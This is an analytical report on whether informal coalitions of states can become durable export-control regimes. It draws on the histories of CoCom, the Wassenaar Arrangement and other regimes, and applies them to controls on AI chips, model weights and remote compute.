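# Can Informal Coalitions of States Become Durable Regimes for Controlling AI?

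## What an informal control coalition is, and what would make it durable

An export control is a national rule that requires a company to get a government licence before sending a listed item or disclosing listed know-how to a foreign country or person. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A buyer refused in one country can often turn to another, so governments have tried since 1949 to control the same goods together. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, Casey (2023) found that analysts class all such coordination as informal because it has never involved legally binding international commitments.

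An informal coalition is a group of states that coordinates policy by political understanding alone. Some coalitions have become control regimes, which are standing arrangements in which states agree on what to control and each applies the controls through its own law. Governments now coordinate controls on AI chips and the machines that make them mostly through coalitions that have not become regimes. Nobody yet knows whether these coalitions will last, and most of the evidence on that question comes from older groups.

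### From a list entry to a shipment

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), 48 governments that coordinate nuclear-related exports, keeps a control list, which is the agreed technical description of the items that members will license. The list includes turboexpanders, turbines that chill a gas by letting it expand. Industrial plants use them to liquefy gases, but they are listed because they can also be used to make heavy water, which certain nuclear reactors need.

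At its 2025 annual meeting, the group lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines actually run, and added helium. The group posts such changes on its website after each meeting and sends a consolidated text to the International Atomic Energy Agency every three years. The agency published the latest one on 21 April 2026. Each government chooses which publication to act on, so two members can work from different versions of the list for a couple of years without either breaking a rule.

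The international part ends there, and the change binds no exporter until someone writes it into law. The Commission did this for the European Union in September 2026, when it updated the Union's dual-use list to match the 2025 decisions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and two other groups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

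A German manufacturer with a foreign order now compares its machine with the entry. If the machine matches, the firm applies to the national licensing authority and names the buyer and the purpose. Officials weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or pass it on, then grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it. A machine that falls just outside the entry may still need a licence, because many states have a "catch-all" rule for unlisted items that seem destined for a weapons programme. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has required all its members to have such a rule since 2003.

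Members do not vote on each other's export licences. The pamphlet *Missile Technology Control Regime* states that the MTCR "does not take export licensing decisions collectively". Other members become involved mainly when one member refuses a licence. A no-undercut rule is an understanding that one member will not approve a sale that another has refused, at least without consulting it. Under the MTCR's version, members must consult each other before considering the export of a listed item that another member has reported refusing, but a member that has consulted may still sell.

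If the exporting state grants a licence, customs officers check it and the machine leaves the country. After that, the exporting state depends largely on the buyer's promises about resale and on the government of the country where the machine now is.

*Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (Ford, 2022) describes how CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated exports to communist states during the Cold War, allowed the most sensitive items to be exported only with every member's consent. None of the present regimes has such a collective veto over individual sales.

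### Why one supplier's controls leak

Because so much is left to national governments, the controls are weak if a second state makes the same machine and doesn't control it. A buyer refused by one supplier can then order from the other. The extent to which such a buyer can get an equivalent item elsewhere is usually called foreign availability.

Cooperation from other sellers matters more for some controls than for others. Casey separates three aims: keeping an item from a foreign buyer, keeping one's own firms out of a trade, and signalling disapproval. The United States once barred its companies from selling voice-print analysers to governments that imprisoned dissidents. That ban could serve its moral purpose even if other sellers stepped in, whereas a ban meant to keep the buyer from getting the item would fail.

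Wolf proposes two standards for controls of that last kind in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, an excerpt from testimony to the US Senate in 2023. A control is effective if it prevents the buyer from getting the item from any source, or makes it harder. It is counterproductive if foreign competitors take the lost sales and use the income to overtake the firms that complied.

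An example with invented numbers shows how the two standards interact. Suppose the world makes 100 machines a year. Country A makes 60, its allies make 30 and everyone else makes 10. One buyer country wants 20 a year and buys 12 from A, 6 from A's allies and 2 from everyone else. Then A refuses to sell to it, first alone and later together with its allies. The table shows how many machines the buyer can still get.

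| Who refuses | Other suppliers fill only their existing orders | Other suppliers redirect sales but cannot raise output | Other suppliers can raise output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone (60% of sales) | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| A and its allies (90%) | 2 | 10 | 20 |

In the middle column, the buyer surprisingly still gets everything it wants, even though A holds 60% of the market and nobody builds an extra machine. The allies and the rest make 40 machines between them. They send 20 to the buyer, and A sells to the customers they dropped, so the control only changes who sells to whom. In Wolf's counterproductive case, the other suppliers can also raise output, so they need not drop anyone, and A loses 12 sales, a fifth of its business, to them.

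Once the allies join, the buyer can get at most 10 machines as long as the outsiders' factories stay the same size. If the outsiders double their output and send all of it to the buyer, the shortage ends. So a coalition with 90% of the market still has to consider how fast the other 10% can grow, including the buyer's own factories.

In practice, refusals can push up the price even where they don't stop the trade, which is why Casey calls controls on widely available goods less effective rather than ineffective. Building capacity also takes time. Casey cites a 2001 study by A. Baskaran of India's space programme, which concluded that a target country willing to invest heavily for fifteen to twenty years will eventually reach a threshold capacity. The US Defense Department found in 2007 that American controls had helped to bring about foreign competition in the space industry, though some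 analysts dispute the finding. Casey adds in a footnote that the more closely a narrow coalition coordinates, the more any hostile supplier outside it matters.

The Export Control Act of 1949 did not require the President to consider foreign availability. The 1969 act did, and it required him to report to Congress whenever he imposed controls despite foreign availability for reasons of national security. By then Europe and Japan had rebuilt their industries, and the United States was no longer the only seller of much of what it wanted to control.

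### Why states avoid treaties

States have kept choosing weaker arrangements than a binding treaty among suppliers, even though such a treaty looks like the natural way to stop leaks. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four reasons: governments want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, escape the politics of ratification, settle matters quickly and quietly, and stay free to modify or renounce the deal later. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, study informal groups that meet regularly and add that states also want to control information, keep the bureaucracy small and manage uncertainty in a crisis.

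Export controls fit this account closely. CoCom's members kept its existence secret until 1953, partly to avoid criticism at home. The US executive has never sought formal approval from Congress to join any of the groups, because it has made no binding commitment that requires it. A technical list also needs revision every year, and few legislatures would want to ratify each change, such as a new temperature range for turboexpanders.

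Informality makes a coalition's commitments less credible. In Lipson's account, states use treaties to stake their national reputation on a promise, and an informal promise is less visible and more equivocal. Informal agreements can still deal with serious matters, and Lipson points out that one settled the Cuban missile crisis. But a government can abandon an informal agreement with less damage to its reputation, so the same informality that helps a coalition get started also makes it easy to leave.

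Informal groups also differ in whom they admit. Casey, borrowing a scheme from the political scientist Robert Keohane, calls a group conditionally open if any state that accepts its published commitments may apply, and restricted if a few states with common interests limit membership to themselves. The four regimes that exist today are conditionally open, while CoCom was restricted. States also coordinate ad hoc, for a specific purpose and without an institution. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, the United States and 37 other countries committed to similar export controls on Russia and Belarus.

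### The five groups, and the Australia Group in particular

Five groups make up most of the record. The four that still exist reported their own membership figures, the most recent of which come from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) and a statement by the chair of the Australia Group (2026).

| Group | Founded | Subject | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
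| CoCom | 1949 (dissolved 1994) | Arms, nuclear and dual-use goods bound for communist states | Most NATO members, Japan and Australia |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology, and related dual-use items | 48 governments |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU |
| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles, drones and the means to make them | 35 countries |
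| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 countries |

The starting dates of these groups are approximate because a group without a treaty has no signing date. CoCom's founders organised the committee itself in January 1950. The seven governments behind the MTCR reached an interim agreement in 1985 and announced the regime in 1987, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a background page from a non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Wolf reprints a US Commerce Department table that dates the Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1992, but the group itself gives 1975.

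The Australia Group is a fairly pure example of an informal control coalition. Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and it had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Australia called a meeting in 1985, and fifteen members started the group. Australia's foreign minister notes in *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (Wong, 2025) that the country remains the group's permanent chair and secretariat. International law in 1985 forbade the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. The treaty banning them outright came into force only in 1997, twelve years after the suppliers began coordinating.

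In the 1990s the Australia Group extended its lists to biological weapons. In June 2002 its members adopted formal guidelines for judging export requests, still not legally binding (Arms Control Association, *The Australia Group at a Glance*). India, the newest member, joined in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025). States can also apply the lists without joining. Albania and Montenegro formally declared in 2025 that they would, the first to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015.

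### Five tests of hardening

Wolf warned in 2023 that the cooperation against Russia could fade unless the allies built it into their laws, policies, schedules and habits of work. This report calls that change "hardening". An informal coalition hardens when it becomes a regime with regular procedures, shared lists, national laws behind them and consequences for members that break ranks. An outsider can check for hardening with five tests.

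1. *Regular procedure.* The group meets on a schedule, crisis or no crisis, with a chair, expert committees and a known way of deciding. This need not involve much machinery. The MTCR has no formal secretariat; France passes the documents round and hosts regular meetings in Paris, and every decision needs consensus, so that any single member can block it. The regime held no plenary at all in 2010 and simply met again the following April.

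2. *A list that is kept up to date.* Removals count as well as additions, since they show that somebody is reviewing the old entries. In December 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement revised its entries on lasers and dropped certain temperature sensors that it no longer thought had military significance. The content of an update matters more than the fact of one. The MTCR updated its list in April 2024, and the only change was to a technical note about iron alloys.

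3. *National law behind it.* Officials in each member state can refuse a licence because of what the group agreed. Wolf observed that most of the allies lacked this power in 2022 and had to squeeze their new export controls on Russia into sanctions law. Where the power exists, the delay is measurable. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced in October that Britain would adopt changes agreed in the regimes' 2025 reviews. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated text in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a trade blog's copy. For the Wassenaar changes that is a year from agreement to law. The EU took about nine months.

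4. *A cost for breaking ranks.* None of the four regimes can fine or prosecute a member. The MTCR has no provisions for compliance or verification, and when questions arise its members take them up bilaterally. Costs can come from elsewhere, though: NTI notes that the United States backs the MTCR with a sanctions law of its own. In such a case one powerful member supplies the penalty, and the test is passed only for as long as that member cares to apply it.

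5. *Survival of a change of leader or threat.* The group goes on after the government that drove it leaves office, or after the danger that prompted it recedes. CoCom failed this test when its members dissolved it after the Soviet collapse. The Australia Group, which began with Iraq, spent part of its June 2026 meeting on Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The third test is probably the best predictor of durability, because a licensing requirement, unlike a political understanding, stays in force without renewal until someone repeals it.

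### Lasting is different from working

A group might pass all five tests and still control very little. Ford argues that the regimes are valuable only for their effect on security, so closing one down can be sensible. On that view, CoCom's end is weak evidence that it failed, because its members had come to think it too restrictive for the post-Cold War world.

A regime can also survive while some of its most important work moves elsewhere, as happened to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2025. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the regimes that year as under significant strain but found no serious effort to dismantle any of them. A Russian veto kept several items off the Wassenaar list, and a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted controls on them anyway. The Arrangement may have survived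 partly because it demands so little, since a government that keeps full discretion over its own licences has few reasons to leave.

Coordination can also be effective without being durable. When Wolf testified, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan were close to a deal on chipmaking equipment for China. He thought this was probably the first time since the Cold War that allies had acted together outside the regimes to control specific items against one country without being prompted by an invasion. The deal had no secretariat or public text, but it included the main suppliers, which the worked example suggests matters a lot as long as other suppliers cannot expand.

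### What there is to control in AI

Chips and chipmaking machines can follow the same path as the turboexpander with little adjustment, because they are physical goods that a list can describe by measurable properties and customs officers can stop. The EU's September 2026 update added some advanced computing circuits and equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are less suited to this kind of control. They are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Regimes already discuss the "intangible" transfer of know-how by email or download, and weights pose the same problem in a more severe form. In the worked example, outsiders had to build factories before they could replace the missing machines, but someone with a copy of the weights can make another at almost no cost, so a single leak can supply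 every buyer.

With hosted access, a customer uses the model over the internet while the weights stay with the developer. Nothing on a conventional control list crosses the border, but the developer can cut a customer off at any time, which an exporter of machines cannot do. The closest thing to a licence rule for such services applies to the hardware. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a US licence requirement on advanced chips bound for certain overseas data centres. These are data centres that remotely supply large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The requirement applies when the chips are exported, re-exported or transferred, and the rented computing needs no separate licence.

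## How allies agreed on a shared list: CoCom from 1949 to 1994

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the oldest of the five groups and the only one aimed at a particular bloc. By 1948 the United States was asking West European governments to join an embargo on the communist states. Britain and France broadly agreed, but several other governments doubted that an embargo was legal or feared that it would compromise their neutrality. The negotiators settled the framework in secret in November 1949. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), says they probably never wrote it down. Members seem to have had a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously.

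CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by the end of 1953. No others joined until Spain in 1985, and Australia became the seventeenth member in 1989.

NATO's members could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks, and didn't want to, so they relied on better technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that this choice committed them to keeping the technology from the bloc, even where it also had civilian uses.

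### The founding bargain

West European governments had a strong financial reason to go along. In 1949 the United States gave them almost $6.3 billion in aid, much of it through the Marshall Plan, its programme for rebuilding the continent. Their imports from and exports to Eastern Europe that year totalled about $1.8 billion. This comparison understates the difference, since aid is mostly a gift and traded goods have to be paid for.

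The U.S. Congress (1951) turned the imbalance into a threat with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, better known as the Battle Act after Laurie Battle, the Alabama congressman whose subcommittee drafted it. The House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on its passage.

Under the act, an American official drew up an embargo list covering arms, atomic materials, petroleum, strategic transport goods and the most important inputs to weapons production. Starting sixty days after an item was listed, any country that knowingly let it go to the Soviet bloc stood to lose all American military, economic and financial aid. The President could continue the aid if cutting it would clearly harm American security, but he had to give his reasons to six congressional committees. He could not make this exception for a country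 that had shipped arms or atomic materials.

No President ever cut off aid under the act. The Office of Technology Assessment couldn't tell whether the threat had worked or whether successive administrations had preferred to avoid a quarrel with allies, but it found that CoCom helped them avoid one. When an ally wanted to sell a listed item, the committee could grant an exception, which the President could then cite as grounds for continuing aid. The exceptions procedure therefore began partly as a way for the United States to avoid cutting off aid under its own law.

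In return, the allies got secrecy, an arrangement without a treaty, and a list that was always shorter than the American one. Secrecy mattered a good deal to them. As late as 1979, West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because some members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it publicly.

By 1955 the aid had shrunk to $2.0 billion, while Western Europe's trade with the East had grown to almost $2.5 billion. CoCom continued for another 39 years, so American aid helps explain how it started but not why it lasted.

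### The machinery in Paris

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members rarely argued about weapons or reactors. The industrial list contained dual-use items such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers, and it accounted for most of the committee's work. This list had three levels of control. Members agreed not to sell embargoed items unless the committee made an exception. They could sell quota items up to a fixed number or value. They could sell watched items freely, but had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale to CoCom.

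The industrial list was secret, but some members published national lists that were almost identical to it. The American list distinguished the items that the allies also controlled from those that only the United States controlled, so anyone could work out CoCom's list by removing the US-only items.

Members reviewed the list every three or four years. For the 1979 review, governments had to submit proposed additions and deletions at least four months in advance, and other members could respond with counterproposals. Members then negotiated in two rounds, and the agreed list took effect after 60 days. In Washington, technical groups prepared by asking who else made each item, what military use it had, and whether Soviet engineers could learn to build it by taking one apart. These groups tended to disappear between reviews, which sometimes delayed the American proposals considerably.

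Between reviews of the list, CoCom mostly handled requests for exceptions. A French firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish hospital, for example, applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it sent the case to the committee in Paris, where members' representatives met every week. Each government considered the machine, the buyer, the stated use and whether the buyer could get something similar elsewhere. The committee was supposed to decide within 18 days unless the deadline was extended, and a single objection was enough to block the sale.

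CoCom's unanimity rule let any member block a change to the list, whether an addition or a deletion. Once an item was listed, any member could keep it there and object to the others' sales of it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, which followed the list review completed in 1985, called the rule essential for additions but harmful for removals. The rule left governments professing support for controls they no longer believed in and enforcing them laxly. The study called for a way to remove items without unanimous consent.

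A government that felt strongly enough could declare a "national interest exception" and sell anyway. According to a State Department official, members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government kept an awkward case away from the committee. When Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China, for example, it raised the matter directly with other governments at a high political level.

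CoCom had only a slight organisation. The founders had planned a ministerial group to set policy, but it soon stopped meeting, and mid-level diplomats and technical specialists ran CoCom from week to week. In 1983 a high-level meeting discussed the Paris office's lack of staff, space and equipment. Improvements followed, but the committee still had no computerised file of its past decisions. Like the present regimes, CoCom left all punishment to national law.

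### How the list grew and was cut

Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from published national lists and private interviews. The Office of Technology Assessment printed their counts, some of which appear below.

| Period | Items at the start | Items at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Founding and Korean War (November 1949 to January 1952) | 86 | 285 |
| 1954 review (March to August) | 265 | 170 |
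| 1958 review (March to July) | 181 | 118 |
| Détente (August 1965 to March 1976) | 161 | 149 |

The list more than tripled in just over two years, mostly during the Korean War. After the truce the Europeans pressed for a minimal definition of strategic goods, and the 1954 review removed about a third of the entries. The 1958 review removed another third. From the mid-1960s the length hardly changed, and most of the work was rewriting technical descriptions to keep up with progress. These counts are only a rough guide to how much trade the list covered, since an entry might describe a single machine or a whole class of them.

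A CIA paper gives three reasons why CoCom gradually loosened its controls in the years up to 1979. The Soviet Union could make more of the controlled items itself, many members wanted the trade that détente made possible, and a growing number of countries outside CoCom sold the same goods.

By then, American officials were pushing the other way. A 1976 report to the US Defense Department by a group under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the West should guard design and manufacturing know-how more than finished products. It even suggested controlling ordinary commercial computers, because using them improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The allies objected that they had no legal authority to control know-how and that nobody could separate it from the product in practice.

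The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 gave the United States an opportunity to push for tighter controls. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, and by 1985 the members had added certain machine tools, robotics, chipmaking equipment, telecommunications switches and software to the list. They also settled a ten-year argument about computers by removing the less powerful ones from the list, even as they tightened the regime overall.

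### Britain breaks ranks over China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a sister committee, ChinCom, to run a stricter embargo on China and North Korea. The extra strictness became known as the "China differential". Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the differential as a punishment for Chinese aggression in Korea, whereas CoCom was meant for a long competition with another superpower.

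The fighting stopped in 1953, but the differential grew the next year because the members cut the Soviet list and left China's unchanged. The Joint Operating Committee's *Consolidation of International China Embargo List (ICEL)* (1954) had to combine three separate lists, including the Soviet list as it stood before the cut. A British firm could sell certain machines to the Soviet Union but not to China, although the Soviet Union could presumably pass them on.

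The United States blocked every attempt to revise the China list, so other members used exceptions to get around it. In March 1957 Kalijarvi, a State Department official, told the Secretary of State that the value of exceptions for embargoed shipments to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to more than $79 million in 1956 (*Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*, 1957). He warned that the issue could divide the United States from Britain and France.

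In December 1955 the US Secretary of State, Dulles, asked London to hold off until the two governments could talk (Dulles 1955, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*), and Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, agreed. The American offer did not come until April 1957. Washington said it would accept some easing of controls on trade with China but also proposed tighter controls on the Soviet bloc in Europe, according to *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, a newspaper report from that month. The United States would keep its own total ban on trade with China.

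Three weeks of talks in Paris failed to produce an agreement. The Press's *Trade with China* (1957) reported that the British government thought it "farcical" to ban the sale of goods to China when the same goods could be sold to Russia. The newspaper expected the other thirteen members to side with Britain.

On 30 May Selwyn Lloyd, Macmillan's successor as foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that Britain would now apply the same lists to China as to the Soviet bloc. Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the change was limited. Goods under embargo for both destinations stayed under embargo, while others moved down to the quota or watch level or were freed from control. Exporters of quota goods would have to wait until the members in Paris had discussed the size of China's quotas. Lloyd said that Britain would keep cooperating in the control system and that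 he expected most other members to follow its example.

Britain faced no visible penalty for the decision. On 5 June a member of parliament asked what the US government had said to Britain about it, and the minister's whole reply in Hansard was "None." On the same day President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw little advantage for the United States in keeping the differential, though he did not advocate abolishing it completely. A note in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (Macmillan, 1957) summarises his remarks. The differential ended that year, and ChinCom stopped operating as a separate body, but CoCom continued.

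CoCom probably survived because Britain rejected only one rule and stayed in the group. It switched to the Soviet list, which every member already accepted for a more dangerous adversary, and announced the change openly after years of consultation. Most members agreed with Britain, which left the United States in the minority. The United States had used its veto to keep the unpopular rule formally in force for about three years, but it could not make a determined government apply it. If Britain had instead abandoned the Soviet list against the wishes of most members, the outcome might have been very different.

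### How exceptions kept members inside

During détente, the annual value of the exceptions CoCom approved grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. In 1977 it refused 31 of the 1,087 cases it considered, or less than 3%. That rate understates the embargo's effect, because governments screened cases first and firms generally didn't apply when they expected to be refused. Still, a member with a plausible civilian sale could usually make it without defying the other members.

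The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refused cases, but it also accounted for about half of all the exceptions, largely because its firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many computers. Its allies found this hypocritical. West German and French officials also cited a computer that the American firm Sperry-Univac wanted to sell to TASS, the Soviet news agency. President Carter refused the licence in July 1978, the contract went to a French company, and Carter reversed his decision in April 1979.

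The United States missed CoCom's deadlines more often than any other member. Many Europeans suspected that it delayed their applications to help its own exporters, but the more likely cause was its review process, which involved several departments and officials who did not know the deadlines existed. The National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States had exploited exceptions for commercial gain and found none.

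Members also had their own reasons to stay. They weren't very enthusiastic about CoCom, but none wanted to be responsible for ending it. The list gave Japan a polite excuse to refuse when the Soviet Union or China asked for something sensitive. Some West German officials thought Japan would be less careful without CoCom. One French official called it "a useful organization because it acts as a brake on technology transfer".

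After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans persuaded the allies to stop granting exceptions for sales of generally embargoed items to the Soviet Union. No member left, which suggests that exceptions were not the only thing holding the coalition together. Members probably stayed because the threat had become more alarming and because they still had some flexibility on exports. They could approve some less sensitive exports at their own discretion, and in 1985 they agreed to process exceptions for China faster.

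### Did it work?

The case for CoCom rests mostly on estimates of delay. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. The National Academies panel judged the regime of the mid-1980s "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". Galeev and Sastry go further and write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they describe a long record of smuggling.

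In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) make the most developed case against CoCom. They argue that controls tend to expand until enforcement suffers, that Moscow got key technologies anyway, and that the controls damaged the alliances they depended on.

They give three reasons for the expansion. Civilian and military industry overlap, so officials who start with weapons end up worrying about trucks and computers. Washington also used export controls to punish unrelated Soviet conduct, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. And members of Congress publicised any Western sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet army, so officials learned to refuse sales when in doubt. In the 1980s the Defense Department still wanted to control personal computers that, as *The Economist* remarked, anybody could buy in a thousand places.

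Lind and Mastanduno's argument that a growing list weakened enforcement fits the American list better than CoCom's. By Cupitt and McIntyre's count, the shared list was much shorter in 1976 than in 1952, and it shrank slightly between 1965 and 1976. Yet Lind and Mastanduno date the worst enforcement problems to the 1970s and 1980s, after a fairly successful 1960s. A growing list can hardly have been the main cause in the 1970s. Détente and the large number of exceptions explain the decline better. The argument is stronger for the 1980s, since many officials told the National Academies panel that the list had become too broad to enforce.

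There is plenty of evidence that Western technology leaked to the Soviet Union despite CoCom. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. American and West German-based firms helped to build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Some damaging sales had official approval. For example, the Nixon administration allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

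The 75% figure can also be read as evidence that the controls had an effect. If three-quarters of the useful technology had to come through spies, then ordinary purchase was presumably difficult, and stolen machines usually arrive without training, spare parts or a service contract. But estimates of the size of this effect differ. Mountain's estimate of two to five years dates from 1978. The Defense Department later calculated, with the help of documents from a Soviet defector, that the American lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, and both came from a department that wanted strong controls. The safest conclusion is that CoCom delayed Soviet electronics by some years, though how many is uncertain.

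Lind and Mastanduno attribute even that delay less to the embargo than to how badly the Soviet economy used the technology it obtained. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and new equipment interrupted production. Hanson found that managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Galeev and Sastry report that a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another.

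The best-known quarrels among the allies came in the 1980s, over a Siberian gas pipeline and over sales of milling machines by Toshiba and Kongsberg. A smaller dispute twenty years earlier shows the same problem. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop exports of large steel pipe for the Friendship oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It expected Britain to refuse in CoCom, so it took the proposal to NATO. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the decision, and Italy and Japan also kept selling. The pipeline was finished about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry. Many Europeans suspected that the real aim was to keep cheap Soviet oil off their market.

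### Conditions that may not recur

CoCom's members gave up little trade. Their trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10% of their total, by Lind and Mastanduno's figures. China, by contrast, is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are all important suppliers to the chip industry. The Soviet bloc also had little to sell in exchange for Western machines, which would have limited its purchases even without an embargo. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked officials and executives abroad whether things would be different without CoCom, the usual answer was "yes, but not much". One computer executive said that the Soviet bureaucracy alone would have deterred him from building a machine in Sverdlovsk.

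The members also depended on the United States for their defence against the country they were embargoing, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept reminding them of that dependence. Today, the Netherlands and Germany face no comparable direct threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals, and has done so.

One advantage remains, since the most advanced technology is again concentrated in the United States and a few of its allies. But Galeev and Sastry point out that CoCom already existed when transistors began to transform telecommunications in the 1950s, whereas a coalition on AI chips has to form after the race has begun. It would also face a country whose own technology companies already sell abroad, while Soviet computers rarely sold even in the rest of the Eastern bloc.

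## How a coalition changes when its target disappears: the Wassenaar Arrangement

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left CoCom's members running an embargo against countries whose reforms they now wanted to help. *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, by Michael Lipson (1999; not the Lipson who explained why states prefer informal agreements), describes in detail what followed. American officials had come to think that the embargo made it harder for Russia to convert its arms factories to civilian work. Several allies worried about losing business and felt that the United States dominated the committee.

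Accounts differ on who first pushed to end CoCom. The American delegation traced the decision to a meeting between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded it. The members still wanted to coordinate export controls. They had learned from the Gulf War of 1991 how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, and in mid-1993 the United States proposed a broader group to deal with such dangers. The members could have reformed CoCom, much as they kept NATO, but Russia and the other former targets saw the committee as a Cold War relic.

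### Two years without a committee

At a meeting in The Hague on 16 November 1993, CoCom's members agreed to close it. They hoped to have a successor ready by the closing date, 31 March 1994, but the new group did not start until 12 July 1996, after a gap that some people called "NoCom".

For those 27 months, no committee existed to review the list or block a sale. Governments kept up the old controls at their own discretion, which they could do because the lists were already part of their national licensing rules. This supports the idea that national law is the most durable part of a regime, but the test is imperfect because the governments expected a successor at any moment, and nobody seems to have measured how strictly each one applied the rules in the meantime.

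Frans Engering, a Dutch official and CoCom's last chair, led the negotiations. In September 1994 the negotiators agreed that states could join if they had adequate export controls, supported the main non-proliferation agreements and behaved responsibly towards Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Russia had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. At a meeting in December, the United States reportedly pressed to start without Russia. The Europeans thought a group without Russia would have little effect or legitimacy. They and Japan were prepared to admit Russia first and settle the Iranian sales later.

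The Americans gave way in June 1995, and 28 states announced the new group that September. Its first plenary, in April 1996, broke down over "undercuts", meaning sales that another member has already refused. Most delegations wanted governments to report an undercut when they issued the licence, but Russia wanted to report it after the sale was complete. According to one report, Russia also insisted on using other members' refusals as sales leads. "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization", one delegate said, and the United States would not set up a secretariat until Russia accepted the earlier deadline.

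Russia accepted the text in July, and 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they had held most of the talks. The states still couldn't agree on whether an American or a German should run its office.

### The old list with a new member

Wassenaar kept much of CoCom's working method. It has one list for arms and another for dual-use goods, with annexes that identify the more sensitive dual-use items. As under CoCom, technical experts draft the entries and national authorities issue the licences. The table compares the main rules of the two groups.

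| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Communist states | None named |
| Members | 17 at most | 33 in 1996, 42 now |
| To change the list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| To sell a sensitive listed item | Every member must agree | The exporting state decides |
| If another member has refused the sale | No sale | The seller reports it afterwards |

Under its founding text, the Arrangement is not aimed at any state or group of states. Members informally treated Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as dangerous, but France and Germany resisted naming any of them. In December 1996 members publicly named one country, Afghanistan, as a conflict area to which none of them had exported arms, so naming it put no member's sales at risk.

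The loss of the veto over sales drew most of the early criticism. In a 2001 report quoted by Casey, the Senate Banking Committee called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the regimes, partly because it had no formal no-undercut rule. John Holum, a senior State Department official, had told senators a year earlier that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM".

The consensus rule for changing the list caused less concern because CoCom had used the same rule. But CoCom's members had all been on one side of the Cold War. Admitting Russia under that rule gave the main former target of the list a veto over additions to it.

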